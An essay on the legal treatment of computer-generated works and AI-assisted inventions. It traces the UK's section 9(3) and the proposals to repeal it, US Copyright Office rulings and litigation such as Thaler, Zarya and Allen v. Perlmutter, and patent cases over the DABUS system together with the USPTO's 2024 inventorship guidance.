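The phrase came from film law. Under the 1956 Act the first owner of a film was the producer, described as the person who made the necessary arrangements, and the new bill extended this formula to sound recordings. Peers saw at once that it was vague. In the debate of 30 November 1987, Lord Morton of Shuna asked whether the producer, the director or the film company made the arrangements for a film such as *Moby Dick* (Hansard, 1987). Lord Lloyd of Hampstead had argued earlier in the debate that nobody makes a film without settling the copyright beforehand,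 and that the formula had worked reasonably well. His argument is a good defence of a vague rule where everyone signs contracts, but a weaker one where the people involved have never met.

The owner of a computer-generated work also gets less protection than an ordinary author. Copyright lasts 50 years from when the work is made, while a human author's copyright now lasts for life plus 70 years. The work carries no moral rights, which are an author's rights to be named on a work and to object to its mutilation. Lord Beaverbrook explained the omission for the government in February 1988. He said that moral rights reflect the personal nature of creative effort, and that the person who makes the arrangements "will not himself have made any personal, creative effort" (Hansard, *Copyright, Designs and Patents Bill*). In the November debate on the copyright term, Lord Young added that the legal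 author would in many cases be a corporate body (Hansard, 1988).

For one class of works, Parliament had thus stopped treating the computer as a mere tool. Under the Act, a work could have no human author, whereas Whitford's committee had assumed that there was always a person behind the output. The Act gives the computer no share of the credit and its contribution no legal weight, so it does not treat the computer as a co-creator either. Ministers changed the official description of what computers could do and made a new attribution rule so that the works would still belong to people or companies. The revision came eleven years after Whitford's report, but only about two and a half years after the white paper that had called a special rule unnecessary.

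Lord Young claimed that the bill was "the first copyright legislation anywhere in the world" to deal specifically with the arrival of artificial intelligence, and hoped it would let people invest in AI systems with confidence. His claim seems to have been accurate, and a few countries followed, including Ireland and New Zealand. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and lists the more ordinary material the drafters also had in mind: statistical data, weather maps, and the output of expert systems, which were programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The law was written for the machines of the 1980s, when producing such material took considerable money and effort.

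### Original works without authors

The Act protects a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work only if it is original. Courts treat originality as a relationship between a work and its author, so a work is original because of something a person put into it. Section 9(3) applies only where no human author exists. Taken literally, it can therefore never have any effect, because a work whose originality came from a person has a human author, and a work without that contribution is not original and has no copyright to allocate.

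The drafters may have been less confused than this suggests. In 1988 British judges tested originality by the author's "skill, labour and judgment", which sounds as if hard work alone could count. Someone who set up a network of weather stations might have put labour into the map without the personal, creative effort that Beaverbrook had in mind. But the white paper had already treated a person who supplies the essential skill and labour as an ordinary author. Goold also argues that skill and judgment were human qualities in every case that used the phrase, and that the contradiction has been there since 1988.

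Later law ruled out that possibility. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice required a work to be its "author's own intellectual creation". In the later *Painer* judgment, it looked for free and creative choices that give the work the author's personal touch. When Goold wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether British judges would return to the older test after Brexit. The Court of Appeal kept the European test in *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023).

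One possible solution is to give "original" a special meaning for machines, such as "new" or "not copied". Goold rejects both. Newness is the test for patents, and copyright has never required it. The same Act applies the "not copied" test to films and sound recordings, which it expressly does not require to be original, so the drafters evidently regarded the two as different. Another possible solution is to read section 9(3) as an exception to originality, as does Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar who has recommended the British rule to other countries. That is roughly what the lobbyists had requested. But the statute lists the kinds of work that it protects without originality, and computer-generated works are not on the list. Section 9(3) appears among the rules on who owns ordinary copyright works.

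The section's origin explains much of this. The lobbyists wanted a right like the one for films, which does not require anyone to be creative. Ministers borrowed the film industry's test of ownership but applied it to poems, pictures and songs, which are protected only if someone was creative in making them.

Government officials think a court is unlikely to conclude that the section can never apply, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. I suspect they are right, since courts dislike interpreting a provision in a way that leaves it with no effect. But as the officials concede, this does not explain what an original work without an author would be.

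There is very little case law. The main case is *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, which the High Court decided in 2006. Nova made a coin-operated pool game and accused competitors of copying it. The judge held that, so far as a computer had generated the images shown during play, their author was the man who had designed the look of the game, devised the rules for drawing each frame, and written the program. The player had contributed no artistic skill or labour and had made none of the necessary arrangements. Goold reads the judgment as treating making the arrangements and supplying originality as the same thing, but the judge seems to have listed them as two separate things the player had not done, so the case gives that reading little support. It does show who was likely to count as the author under section 9(3) in 2006. An American court had reached a similar result about an arcade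 game in 1982 without any such provision.

Goold concludes that section 9(3) is either redundant or unjustified. If computer-generated works must be original, ordinary copyright already covers every work that qualifies. If they need not be, the section gives a monopoly over material that would otherwise be free for everyone to use, and that monopoly needs a justification. *Time to repeal section 9(3)* argues for repeal on different grounds. Despite the lobbyists' fears, judges have been willing to treat highly automated output as the ordinary work of a human author, which leaves less and less for section 9(3) to cover. *THJ*, for example, concerned charts that a program for options traders drew on the screen. Nobody had drawn the individual charts, but the court held that the program designer's choice of layout, colours and lettering was enough for copyright, although only against close copies.

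This argument is strongest for programs like the one in *THJ*, whose designers decide in advance what the output will look like, and weaker for image generators, whose designers do not. Section 9(3) therefore has less room to apply to the weather maps it was written for, and more to generated images, which its drafters could hardly have foreseen.

### Two consultations with opposite answers

In October 2021 the government opened its first public consultation on whether to keep the rule. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *UKIPO's public consultation on AI and IP* (2022) explains that it asked whether protecting works without a human author struck the right balance in encouraging and rewarding investment in AI creativity. The options were to leave the law unchanged, remove the protection, or replace it with a narrower, shorter-lasting right. In June 2022 the government chose to leave the law unchanged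 because it had no evidence that the protection did harm and thought AI was still at an early stage.

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. A second consultation, on copyright and AI generally, ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. This time officials said they preferred to remove the protection for computer-generated works unless respondents gave enough evidence of its benefits. Most of the argument was about training AI models on other people's work, and fewer than half of respondents answered the questions on computer-generated works.

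| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Should the current protection stay? | 78 per cent of online respondents who answered were against keeping it |
| Would the legislation benefit from legal clarity? | 87 per cent of online respondents who answered said yes |
| How would removal affect your organisation? | 34 per cent answered, of whom 41 per cent expected a minor or significant negative effect |

The government's report gives reasons to treat these figures with caution. Most responses came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted template letters that campaigners had distributed. The 78 per cent therefore reflects who took part more than what the country thinks. The 41 per cent is weaker evidence against removal than it looks, because it is a share of about a third of respondents, or roughly one in seven overall. These respondents' most common written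 complaint was that removal would cause confusion and that reform might be better. AI companies, whose investment Lord Young had hoped to encourage, showed little interest. OpenAI told the government that removal would not affect it, because it does not "claim copyright over generated outputs".

Respondents who supported removal often did so because they feared a flood of AI content that would compete with human work. Removal might not help them much. People make AI content because it is cheap, and without copyright it becomes even cheaper to copy and use. Goold had considered the opposite argument, that unprotected machine works would sell at low prices and undercut human authors. He did not think this a good reason to protect them, but the argument's economics seem more plausible than the respondents'. A publisher who wants a picture for a book cover may prefer a free one, unless it is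 worth paying for the right to stop others from using it.

The government published its conclusions on 18 March 2026. It doubted the rule mainly because the original rationale no longer held. In the 1980s computer-generated works could be difficult and costly to produce, so investors might need copyright to recover their money. Now a model can produce them in large quantities at very low cost, and officials were not convinced that the market would fail to supply them without protection. Goold had made the same argument in 2021. Building the model still costs a great deal, but its developer usually recovers that money by charging for use of the model, which doesn't require owning what users make with it. OpenAI's response is consistent with this.

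Officials added two other reasons. The database right, which came from an EU directive of the 1990s, now probably covers some of the material the rule was meant for, such as compilations of weather data. And the United States and China, which have no such rule, attract more investment in AI than Britain. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ from Britain in many other ways, but it makes it hard to argue that the rule is essential. India, Hong Kong, Singapore and New Zealand have similar provisions, which their courts have hardly tested either.

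On section 9(3), the government first proposes to "continue to monitor the use and impact of this protection", and then, "in the absence of evidence of its ongoing value", proposes that Parliament should remove it. It sets no date and no test for what would count as evidence of value. Removal has become the default, but section 9(3) remains law until Parliament repeals it. Three accounts each report part of this conclusion. Proskauer, an American law firm, reports that the government "proposes removing" the protection. Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* describes a potential repeal. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, a post from the intellectual property blog IPKat, says there will be "no immediate changes".

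The government kept the rule in 2022 because nobody had shown that it did harm, but proposed dropping it in 2026 because hardly anyone had shown that it did any good. Both reasons could have applied in either year, and the evidence had changed less than the burden of proof. By 2026, however, anyone with a phone could make a computer-generated work, and writers, artists and musicians had organised against the rule.

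Repeal would bring British law back close to where Whitford left it. The government's report describes works made "using AI as a tool" as ordinary copyright works, provided that they contain a person's creative expression. University of Cambridge researchers want something similar, with official guidance on how much "creative intellectual effort" a person must contribute. Officials no longer claim, as they did in 1977, that there is always a person behind the output. They accept that some works have no author and propose to leave those works unowned, as the American human authorship requirement does. *Submission* (2025), a response from New Zealand to the consultation, instead proposes amending section 9(3) to cover generative AI directly, because such systems are more than a tool but not fully creative.

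### Who owns the fox on the bicycle?

Suppose the father from the first section types "a fox on a bicycle, birthday card" into an image generator and posts the first result online. A greetings card company prints the picture and sells thousands of copies. He wants the company to stop or pay.

He would first claim to be an ordinary author, which requires the picture to express his own creative choices. He chose a fox and a bicycle, but copyright does not protect ideas as such, and the program decided everything about how the fox looks, so he would probably lose. In *Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun*, a Chinese court protected an image because the claimant had determined some of its details through his prompts, but a seven-word prompt determines very little of an image.

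Since the father is not the author, he can turn to section 9(3), which applies only to works with no human author. The card company would argue that a picture without an author cannot be original, and there is a real chance that a judge would agree. If the judge instead found that the section could still apply, the father would have to show that he made the arrangements necessary for the picture. The government thinks that the person who entered the prompt will usually have done so, so the father would win. If he made the picture in 2026, his copyright would last until the end of 2076, but he could not insist on having his name on the cards.

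The developer of the image generator has a competing claim. In *Nova* the judge chose the man who had built the game over the person who played it, and a seven-word prompt may look more like playing than building. The father could reply that Nova's designer had drawn the balls and the table, while no one at the developer had ever thought of this fox. He could also cite the minister, Beaverbrook, who told the Lords in 1987 that when a record company commissions an independent studio to make a sound recording, the record company makes the arrangements. On that view the father is like the record company, and the developer is like the studio's owner. I find this the better argument, although a record company pays for a session and takes a commercial risk, and the father did neither. The developer's terms of use may well settle the matter between the two of them, but they cannot create a copyright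 if the picture is not original.

After repeal, the father would have only his first argument, and the card company could print the fox without paying. The repealing statute would determine whether pictures made before repeal kept their protection. He could still own anything he had added himself, such as a verse inside the card, and if he had redrawn the fox by hand, he might own the altered picture for his lifetime plus 70 years.

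If he had asked for a three-second clip of the same fox wobbling down the same road, it would have protection that the still picture lacked. British copyright in films and sound recordings does not depend on creativity, and the government expects AI-generated music and video to keep it after repeal. British law also treats photographing a single frame of a film as copying the film. Part of a film's copyright goes to its producer, whom the Act defines as the person who makes the arrangements necessary for making the film, so the father and the developer could have the same dispute over the clip.

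## The United States Copyright Office and generative AI, 2022 to 2026

American law has nothing like section 9(3). If the father with the picture of a fox on a bicycle lived in the United States, he would own copyright in it only if he was its author in the ordinary sense. Examiners at the U.S. Copyright Office would be the first officials to rule on that. Copyright arises without registration, but an American owner generally needs the Office's decision, favourable or not, before suing for infringement.

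The examiners work from a manual, the *Compendium of U.S. Copyright Office Practices*. Its 1973 edition excluded works without a human origin. The 1984 edition defined "authorship" as implying that a work must "owe its origin to a human being", and it excluded anything that nature, plants or animals had produced by themselves. Under the 2014 edition, which dealt with machines more directly, examiners register a work only if a human being created it, and they refuse anything that a machine produces randomly or automatically "without any creative input or intervention from a human author". By 2021 the manual also quoted Register Kaminstein's 1965 question about whether the computer had merely assisted, but no edition gave examiners a way to decide how much human input was enough.

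### An application that named a machine

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture of train tracks running into a portal framed by green and purple plants. He named his AI program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author and himself only as the owner, and stated that the machine had made the picture autonomously. Examiners in 1965 had feared that applicants would hide the computer's part, but Thaler disclosed it, apparently because he wanted a ruling on the principle. He was also making a similar claim to patent offices. The Copyright Office refused him in 2019, and its Review Board, which hears the last appeal inside the Office, upheld the refusal on 14 February 2022. Because Thaler denied that any person had contributed, the Office did not have to work out how the picture was made.

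He then sued. Judge Beryl Howell of the federal trial court in Washington ruled against him on 18 August 2023 (Managing IP, *No copyright for AI-generated art, US judge rules*), calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". On appeal, the D.C. Circuit (2025) unanimously agreed on 18 March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being". Judge Patricia Millett pointed to provisions of the Act that make little sense for a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application must give the author's nationality or domicile. The words "in the first instance" leave room for companies, which count as authors of what their employees write.

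The court's ruling was narrow. Millett decided the case on the statute and did not address the constitutional arguments, as the National Constitution Center's *Federal court rules artificial intelligence machines can’t claim copyright authorship* explains. Thaler had also argued, as a fallback, that he was the author because he had built the machine, but Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025) reports that the court considered this argument waived. The ruling therefore shows that a program cannot be an author, but gives almost no guidance on whether the program's user is one. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect because an applicant can name the person who used the AI as the author.

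The appeals court declined to rehear the case in May 2025, and Thaler went to the Supreme Court in October. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Solicitor General filed the government's brief against him on 23 January 2026. The justices declined to hear the case in early March, as PetaPixel's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear AI Image Copyright Case* (2026) reports. Their refusal sets no precedent, so the appeals court's ruling binds only the federal courts below it, but no American court has ruled otherwise.

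### A comic book and a duty to disclose

Kristina Kashtanova registered the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* without mentioning that the pictures came from Midjourney, a program that generates images from written prompts. When officials found out, they began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova replied that the images had taken hundreds or thousands of prompts. On 21 February 2023 the Office replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the way Kashtanova had chosen the images and arranged them with the text, but not the images themselves. The Office had accepted Thaler's own account of how his work was made, but here it found that software had produced images that Kashtanova had claimed.

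On 16 March 2023, the Office issued registration guidance for all applicants. Anyone whose work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material must now disclose it and briefly describe what the human author contributed. The Office does not ask which tools were used or how much each produced. The guidance repeated the 1965 question and compared prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist, a comparison that most of the argument has relied on since. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the result will probably be recognizable as such a poem, but the system determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure.

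Examiners still cannot tell from a picture how someone made it. They learned that Jason Allen had used AI because his picture, discussed below, had been in the national news. An applicant who says nothing will probably get a certificate, as in 1965. But keeping quiet is now riskier, because the Office can cancel the registration, as it did with Kashtanova's, and an opponent in court can attack it. In 2023 a federal judge in New Mexico invalidated a registration whose owner had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. The duty to disclose therefore has little effect during examination and more in a later lawsuit, when the other side has a reason to investigate how the work was made.

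### Why prompts are not enough

In August 2023 the Office asked the public for comments on AI and copyright. It received more than 10,000, about half of which dealt with who, if anyone, owns what these systems produce. The Office's response, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2*, published on 29 January 2025, concludes that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output.

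The reasoning starts from the rule that copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The Supreme Court has described the author as the person who translates an idea into a fixed expression. People who commission work often fail this test. In *S.O.S. v. Payday*, an appeals court held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do was not an author of the code. A person can still be the author when a helper only transcribes their expression. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, a man gave a printer maps and detailed directions for combining them. The court held that he could be the author because the printer had not altered the substance of his expression.

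The Office places prompts on the *Payday* side of this line. To show why, its staff asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with many instructions about fog, lighting and focus. The picture had the cat, the spectacles and the pipe, but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt had asked for. The system also filled in everything the prompt left out, including the cat's breed and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. Entering the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

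In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times makes no difference to whether the output can be copyrighted. The Office compares each revision to rolling the dice again, and the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

The commission cases only partly support the Office. The woman in *Payday* lost because the programmers had a better claim, and the code would have had an author whoever won. When the Office rejects a prompter, no one else has a claim, so the picture belongs to nobody. Its officials defend that result as policy, arguing that patents, trade secrets and software copyright already reward developers, and that a large volume of protected machine output could crowd out human work. The officials recommended no change in the law and promised to keep watching the technology, much as CONTU had advised in 1978.

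### What the Office does register

Officials distinguish between uses of AI rather than kinds of AI. The country singer Randy Travis has had limited speech since a stroke. His team recorded another singer, James Dupré, and used a model trained on Travis's old recordings to turn the performance into Travis's voice, keeping Dupré's phrasing and timing. The Office registered the recording because people had supplied the expression and the model had only changed the voice.

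Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma* shows how the Office treats an AI image made from a person's own picture. Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses by hand, gave the drawing to an AI system and asked for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems and leaves in the result visibly come from the drawing. The Office registered the work in March 2023, but the registration covers only the human drawing that remains perceptible. Anyone may use the realistic lips, the lighting and the shadows.

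In December 2023 the Review Board refused to register *Suryast*. The applicant had given an AI painting program his own photograph and told it to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Board found that he had too little creative control over the output and that his photograph did not show through clearly enough. Both applicants had started with their own work, so the cases differ in degree, and an applicant whose photograph was partly visible in the output could not easily predict the decision. India's copyright office had registered *Suryast* in 2020 with the AI tool listed as co-author, then issued a notice withdrawing the registration a year later.

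A person can also get copyright protection for arranging material that a machine made. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image software company Invoke, used its software to make *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. He started from a generated picture and then used inpainting, in which the user marks a region of an image and the system fills it again from a new prompt. The Office refused to register the work in 2024. After Keirsey sent a time-lapse video of the process, it registered the picture on 30 January 2025, one day after publishing its report, for the selection, coordination and arrangement of the generated parts. Harvard Law School's *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025) reasonably treats the registration as partly an advertisement for Invoke, though the publicity does not change the Office's decision.

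According to The Patry Copyright Blog's *Cheese and AI* (2025), the changes to the picture took ten minutes and left it looking much as it had before. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025) raises the more serious objection that inpainting is itself a form of prompting, so the Office has credited about 35 small prompts and dismissed hundreds of large ones. The Office answers that inpainting lets the user decide where each element goes. This difference is real and explains why Keirsey's copyright covers the arrangement but none of its individual elements, including the slice of cheese. But a prompt can also ask for a particular arrangement, so the distinction holds only while systems follow such requests less reliably than they follow a marked region.

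### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

The main test case is *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney in 2022, and it won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. He applied to register it on 21 September that year without mentioning AI. When the examiner asked how he had made it, Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, then enlarged the chosen image and retouched it in Photoshop. He would not disclose the prompts, comparing disclosure to explaining a magic trick. The examiner thought the retouching showed new creative authorship and offered to consider registration if Allen disclaimed what Midjourney had generated, but he declined. The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and Allen sued in September 2024. The dispute is therefore about the underlying image, since he could probably have registered a copyright in his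 own changes.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a studio portrait of Oscar Wilde against the objection that a machine had made it. Photographers still leave much to the camera, and a wildlife photographer who sets one up and goes home does not choose when it takes the picture. People who wrote to the Office also cited Jackson Pollock, who could not have known where every drop of paint would land.

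The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that the court in *Sarony* looked at how the photographer had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. A photographer also does not own everything in the frame. In *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013), an appeals court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. The Office's report adds that Pollock chose the colours and layers and moved his own body to place them, and that what matters is a person's degree of control, whether or not the result is predictable.

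This disposes of the comparison with *Sarony*, but the comparison with a wildlife camera is harder to answer. The photographer fixes the place, angle and exposure. Allen says he specified the subject, genre, tone, colours, composition and degree of realism, which is more. The Office needs to show that his choices did not take effect as a photographer's do, and its best evidence is how Midjourney handles prompts. A camera pointed upwards takes a picture from below, but Midjourney's instructions warned users that asking for a party with no cake would probably produce a cake, and the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" gave twelve quite different pitchers.

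That evidence holds for 2022 but has become less reliable since. In a footnote, the Office's lawyers say that the case does not concern models released in early 2025, which let users edit an image in plain English. Those models appeared within weeks or months of the Office's report. A father who can tell the system to keep the fox, turn the bicycle red and lower the sun, and get exactly that, is closer to the man with the maps than to the woman in *Payday*. The Office allowed for this in 2025 when it wrote that prompts might one day give users enough control over the output. It also noted that many systems now rewrite a user's prompt before acting on it, which weakens the user's control.

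Allen's other argument is that he chose the image. He cites *Alfred Bell v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), in which a judge suggested that an engraver startled by thunder could adopt the accidental result as his own. The Office answers that the engraver made the slip himself, while Allen wants to adopt what something else produced. Daniel Gervais, a law professor who commented on the Office's inquiry, argues persuasively that someone who goes into a gallery wanting an elephant at sunset, and finds one, has not painted it. Allen's lawyers accept that picking up a shell on a beach may not make it yours.

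These examples involve one choice among finished things, but Allen's process was more complex. Midjourney offered four images at a time, and he used a feature that generates new images resembling the one selected, so at least one of his choices shaped what came next. The Office's lawyers describe this feature and also maintain, correctly, that he could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. Still, the feature gives him a better argument than the gallery visitor has. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court, in the Chinese case from the previous section, recognized a man as the author of an image he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments. Allen's position would be stronger if he had shown anyone his prompts, because nobody can check how closely the picture follows his instructions without them.

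The outcome of Allen's case may depend largely on whether Judge William Martínez sees the dispute as a question about the statute or about the facts. Since 2024, federal judges have interpreted statutes themselves, with no duty to defer to an agency's reading. The Office's lawyers accept this, but argue that the meaning of "author" is settled and that the Office only applied it to facts about Midjourney, a matter on which courts do defer. If Martínez agrees, Allen must show that the Office's finding was unreasonable. If he decides that how much control makes someone an author is a question about the statute, he can answer it afresh. The Office says that even a win would not give Allen his certificate, because the court could only send the application back for reconsideration.

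Both sides had finished their written arguments by early 2026, and the law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending on 28 May, and no ruling appears to have followed as of early December.

### A mathematics paper signed by a model

Suppose an AI company posts a five-page mathematics paper that names its language model as the author. The company's researchers gave the model the problem and checked its proof.

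If the company applied to register the paper with the model as its author, the Office would refuse, as it refused Thaler. The company could instead name its researchers, whose work it would own as their employer, but the Office would want to know what they wrote. Giving the model a problem is prompting, which would not make them authors, and checking a proof adds no expression to it, however much skill it takes. If the researchers rewrote passages, added an introduction or reorganized the argument, the company could register those contributions after disclosing that the model wrote the rest. If the signature is accurate and the model wrote all five pages, there is nothing to register, and anyone in the United States may reprint them.

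The company would lose less than this suggests. American copyright excludes ideas, principles and discoveries, so anyone could use the theorem and the proof even if a person had found them. Only the wording and presentation could have been protected. The company would lose more with a novel by the same model, because nearly everything of value in it would be expression. In Britain, while section 9(3) survives, the company could at least argue that it had made the necessary arrangements for the paper, though it would face the same objection about originality as the father with his fox.

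The paper is an easy case because the company put the model's name on it. If the company had listed three employees instead, an examiner would have seen five pages of ordinary mathematics and had no reason to ask who wrote them.

### An old rule and a new description

The Office insists that it has changed nothing. Its lawyers told the court in Colorado that the Register of 1965 "simply restated" an established standard, and that the 2023 guidance did the same. They are mostly right about attribution, since the manual has implied since 1973 that only a human can be an author. Even the test of control has a precedent in the questions examiners asked computer composers in the 1970s. But CONTU's short answer, that the author is whoever employs the computer, no longer holds.

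Since 1909, application forms have asked people to identify the new matter in a work that reuses earlier material. The 2023 guidance creates a new duty by extending that practice to material with no author.

The larger change is in how officials describe the machine. In 1965 they only asked whether a machine might do an author's work, and in 1978 CONTU denied that it contributed any authorship. Nearly 45 years later, in the *Zarya* decision, the Office found that a machine had produced the expression in pictures that a person claimed. It now routinely sorts a single work into human and machine parts. In effect, the Office describes the machine as a co-creator of some works but refuses to give it, or anyone on its behalf, legal credit for its part. It still treated the AI used for Randy Travis's recording as a tool. By the standard used here, the Office revised its description of the machine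 for some uses and kept its attribution rule.

The Trump administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the Register who oversaw the report, in May 2025. While she fought the dismissal in court, the administration's lawyers defended her Office's position against both Thaler and Allen, so politics does not explain the change.

The Office has also said it would change its position if AI systems gave users real control over the expression in the output. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it repeated a plan to supplement the 2023 guidance and update the manual. A year later, its lawyers were still citing the manual's 2021 edition as current and defending a finding about Midjourney as it worked in 2022.

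## Patent offices and inventions made with AI, 2018 to 2026

Stephen Thaler, who failed to register his machine's picture, began a similar campaign at patent offices in 2018, naming another of his AI systems as an inventor. More money is at stake there, because a patent, unlike copyright, covers the invention itself and not just a description of it. Once an office grants a patent, the owner can stop everyone else from using the invention, usually for 20 years, even if they arrive at it independently. A drug company that cannot patent its molecule may lose most of what the drug would have earned.

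An applicant has to name the inventor because the right to a patent starts with that person. In the United States, an employer or university owns a patent only if the inventor transfers that right. American courts identify the inventor by asking who conceived the invention, meaning who formed in their mind "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". For a lighter bicycle, conception comes when someone has settled on a particular frame that a competent bicycle maker could build without long experiments. The goal of making a lighter bicycle is not enough, nor is a research plan to try different alloys. Building the frame, which patent lawyers call reduction to practice, does not by itself make anyone an inventor.

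Conception does not require certainty that an invention will work, either. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that a company's scientists had conceived of treating HIV with the drug AZT before they knew it would work in people. Government researchers did not become co-inventors by confirming that the drug acted against the virus.

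### A machine named as inventor

In October and November 2018 Thaler filed applications in Britain and at the European Patent Office for a food and drink container and a flashing light for attracting attention in an emergency. He named DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience) as the inventor and claimed the rights for himself as its owner. He later filed in the United States, Australia, South Africa and elsewhere. He said DABUS had made the inventions without him, and officials generally proceeded on that basis, so their rulings did not establish what DABUS had actually done.

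The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications, and its Legal Board of Appeal upheld the refusal in December 2021. The Board held that an inventor under the European Patent Convention must be a person with legal capacity. As a fallback, Thaler had offered to name no inventor and to claim the inventions as the machine's owner. The Board rejected this too, because under the Convention the right to a patent belongs to the inventor or the inventor's successor, and a machine has no rights to transfer. But the Board added that it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of a device from naming himself as the inventor.

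In Britain, Thaler lost at every level, ending with the Supreme Court in December 2023, as ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI* mentions. He had argued that whoever owns a thing owns what it produces, as an orchard's owner owns its apples. The judges replied that this doctrine applies to physical things, which inventions are not. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, noted that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and called DABUS "a highly sophisticated tool". The court expressly did not address whether the law should protect inventions that machines make autonomously.

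In July 2021, South Africa granted Thaler a patent that named DABUS as the inventor. The grant is limited evidence of official acceptance because the South African office registers patents after checking the paperwork, without examining whether the invention deserves one, and it published no reasoning about machine inventors. A court could still revoke the patent.

On 30 July 2021, two days after the South African office published its grant, the Australian judge Jonathan Beach held that DABUS could be an inventor. He reasoned that the Australian statute did not define "inventor", that the word is an agent noun like "computer" or "dishwasher", and that an agent can be a thing. Beach was the only judge to accept a machine as an inventor, but he also held that Thaler, as the owner and controller of DABUS, could obtain the patent through it.

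In April 2022 five judges of Australia's Federal Court unanimously reversed Justice Beach's ruling that DABUS, an AI system, could be an inventor. They read the statute as requiring every entitlement to a patent to derive from a human inventor. They also noted that the parties had agreed that DABUS was the inventor, so no court had considered whether Thaler or someone else might qualify. They left any change in the law to Parliament, and the High Court declined to hear the case that November. Beach's ruling had lasted less than nine months, the shortest time before a revision in any of the cases so far.

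The United States Patent and Trademark Office rejected the AI system DABUS as an inventor on 22 April 2020. The Federal Circuit agreed in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in American statutes ordinarily means a human being. The judges stressed that they had not considered whether people could patent inventions they made with the help of AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

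Thaler could probably have avoided most of these defeats by naming himself as the inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a version of the form that named him as inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

### The test of 2024

After *Thaler v. Vidal*, American applicants who used AI could still name themselves as inventors, but they needed to know how much of the work had to be their own.

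President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave the Patent Office 120 days to publish guidance on AI and inventorship, with examples in which AI played different roles. Kathi Vidal, the office's director, issued the guidance on 13 February 2024, two weeks early. The office had been working on the question before the order. It had asked for public comments in August 2019 and again in February 2023, when 69 people and organisations replied in writing.

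In USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), officials borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), which courts use to decide whether a member of a team is a joint inventor. Under the three Pannu factors, that person must:

1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention or its reduction to practice;
2. make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the whole invention; and
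3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any of these factors is not an inventor. The Patent Office applied them even to a person who had worked alone with an AI system, in effect measuring her contribution as if the system were a colleague. She had to pass for every claim, meaning each of the numbered statements that define what a patent covers.

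The guidance also contained five principles, which officials presented as aids rather than rules. Using AI does not disqualify an inventor. Giving an AI system a problem is not enough to make someone an inventor, though constructing a prompt to draw out a particular solution may be. Recognising that an output is useful is not necessarily enough, but significantly changing the output can be, as can successfully experimenting with it in some fields. Someone who builds or trains a system to solve a specific problem may be an inventor of what it produces. Merely owning or overseeing the system does not make someone an inventor, a principle that would also have defeated Thaler's argument from ownership.

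Vidal's officials called AI a tool but did not treat it as a mere tool. They wrote that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". This resembles the Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 test for computer authorship. USPTO's *AI and inventorship guidance* (2024), a blog post published with the guidance, likewise describes the task as judging the human share when AI "also contributed". The office thus adopted the co-creator framing but gave AI no rights.

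The officials also told applicants that their existing duty of candour could require them to disclose evidence that an AI system had made a contribution credited to a named inventor. Examiners could demand more information if they had reason to doubt an inventor's role. But the Patent Office still presumed that the people named on the form were the inventors, and expected applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. Like the copyright examiners of 1965, its examiners depended largely on what applicants chose to tell them.

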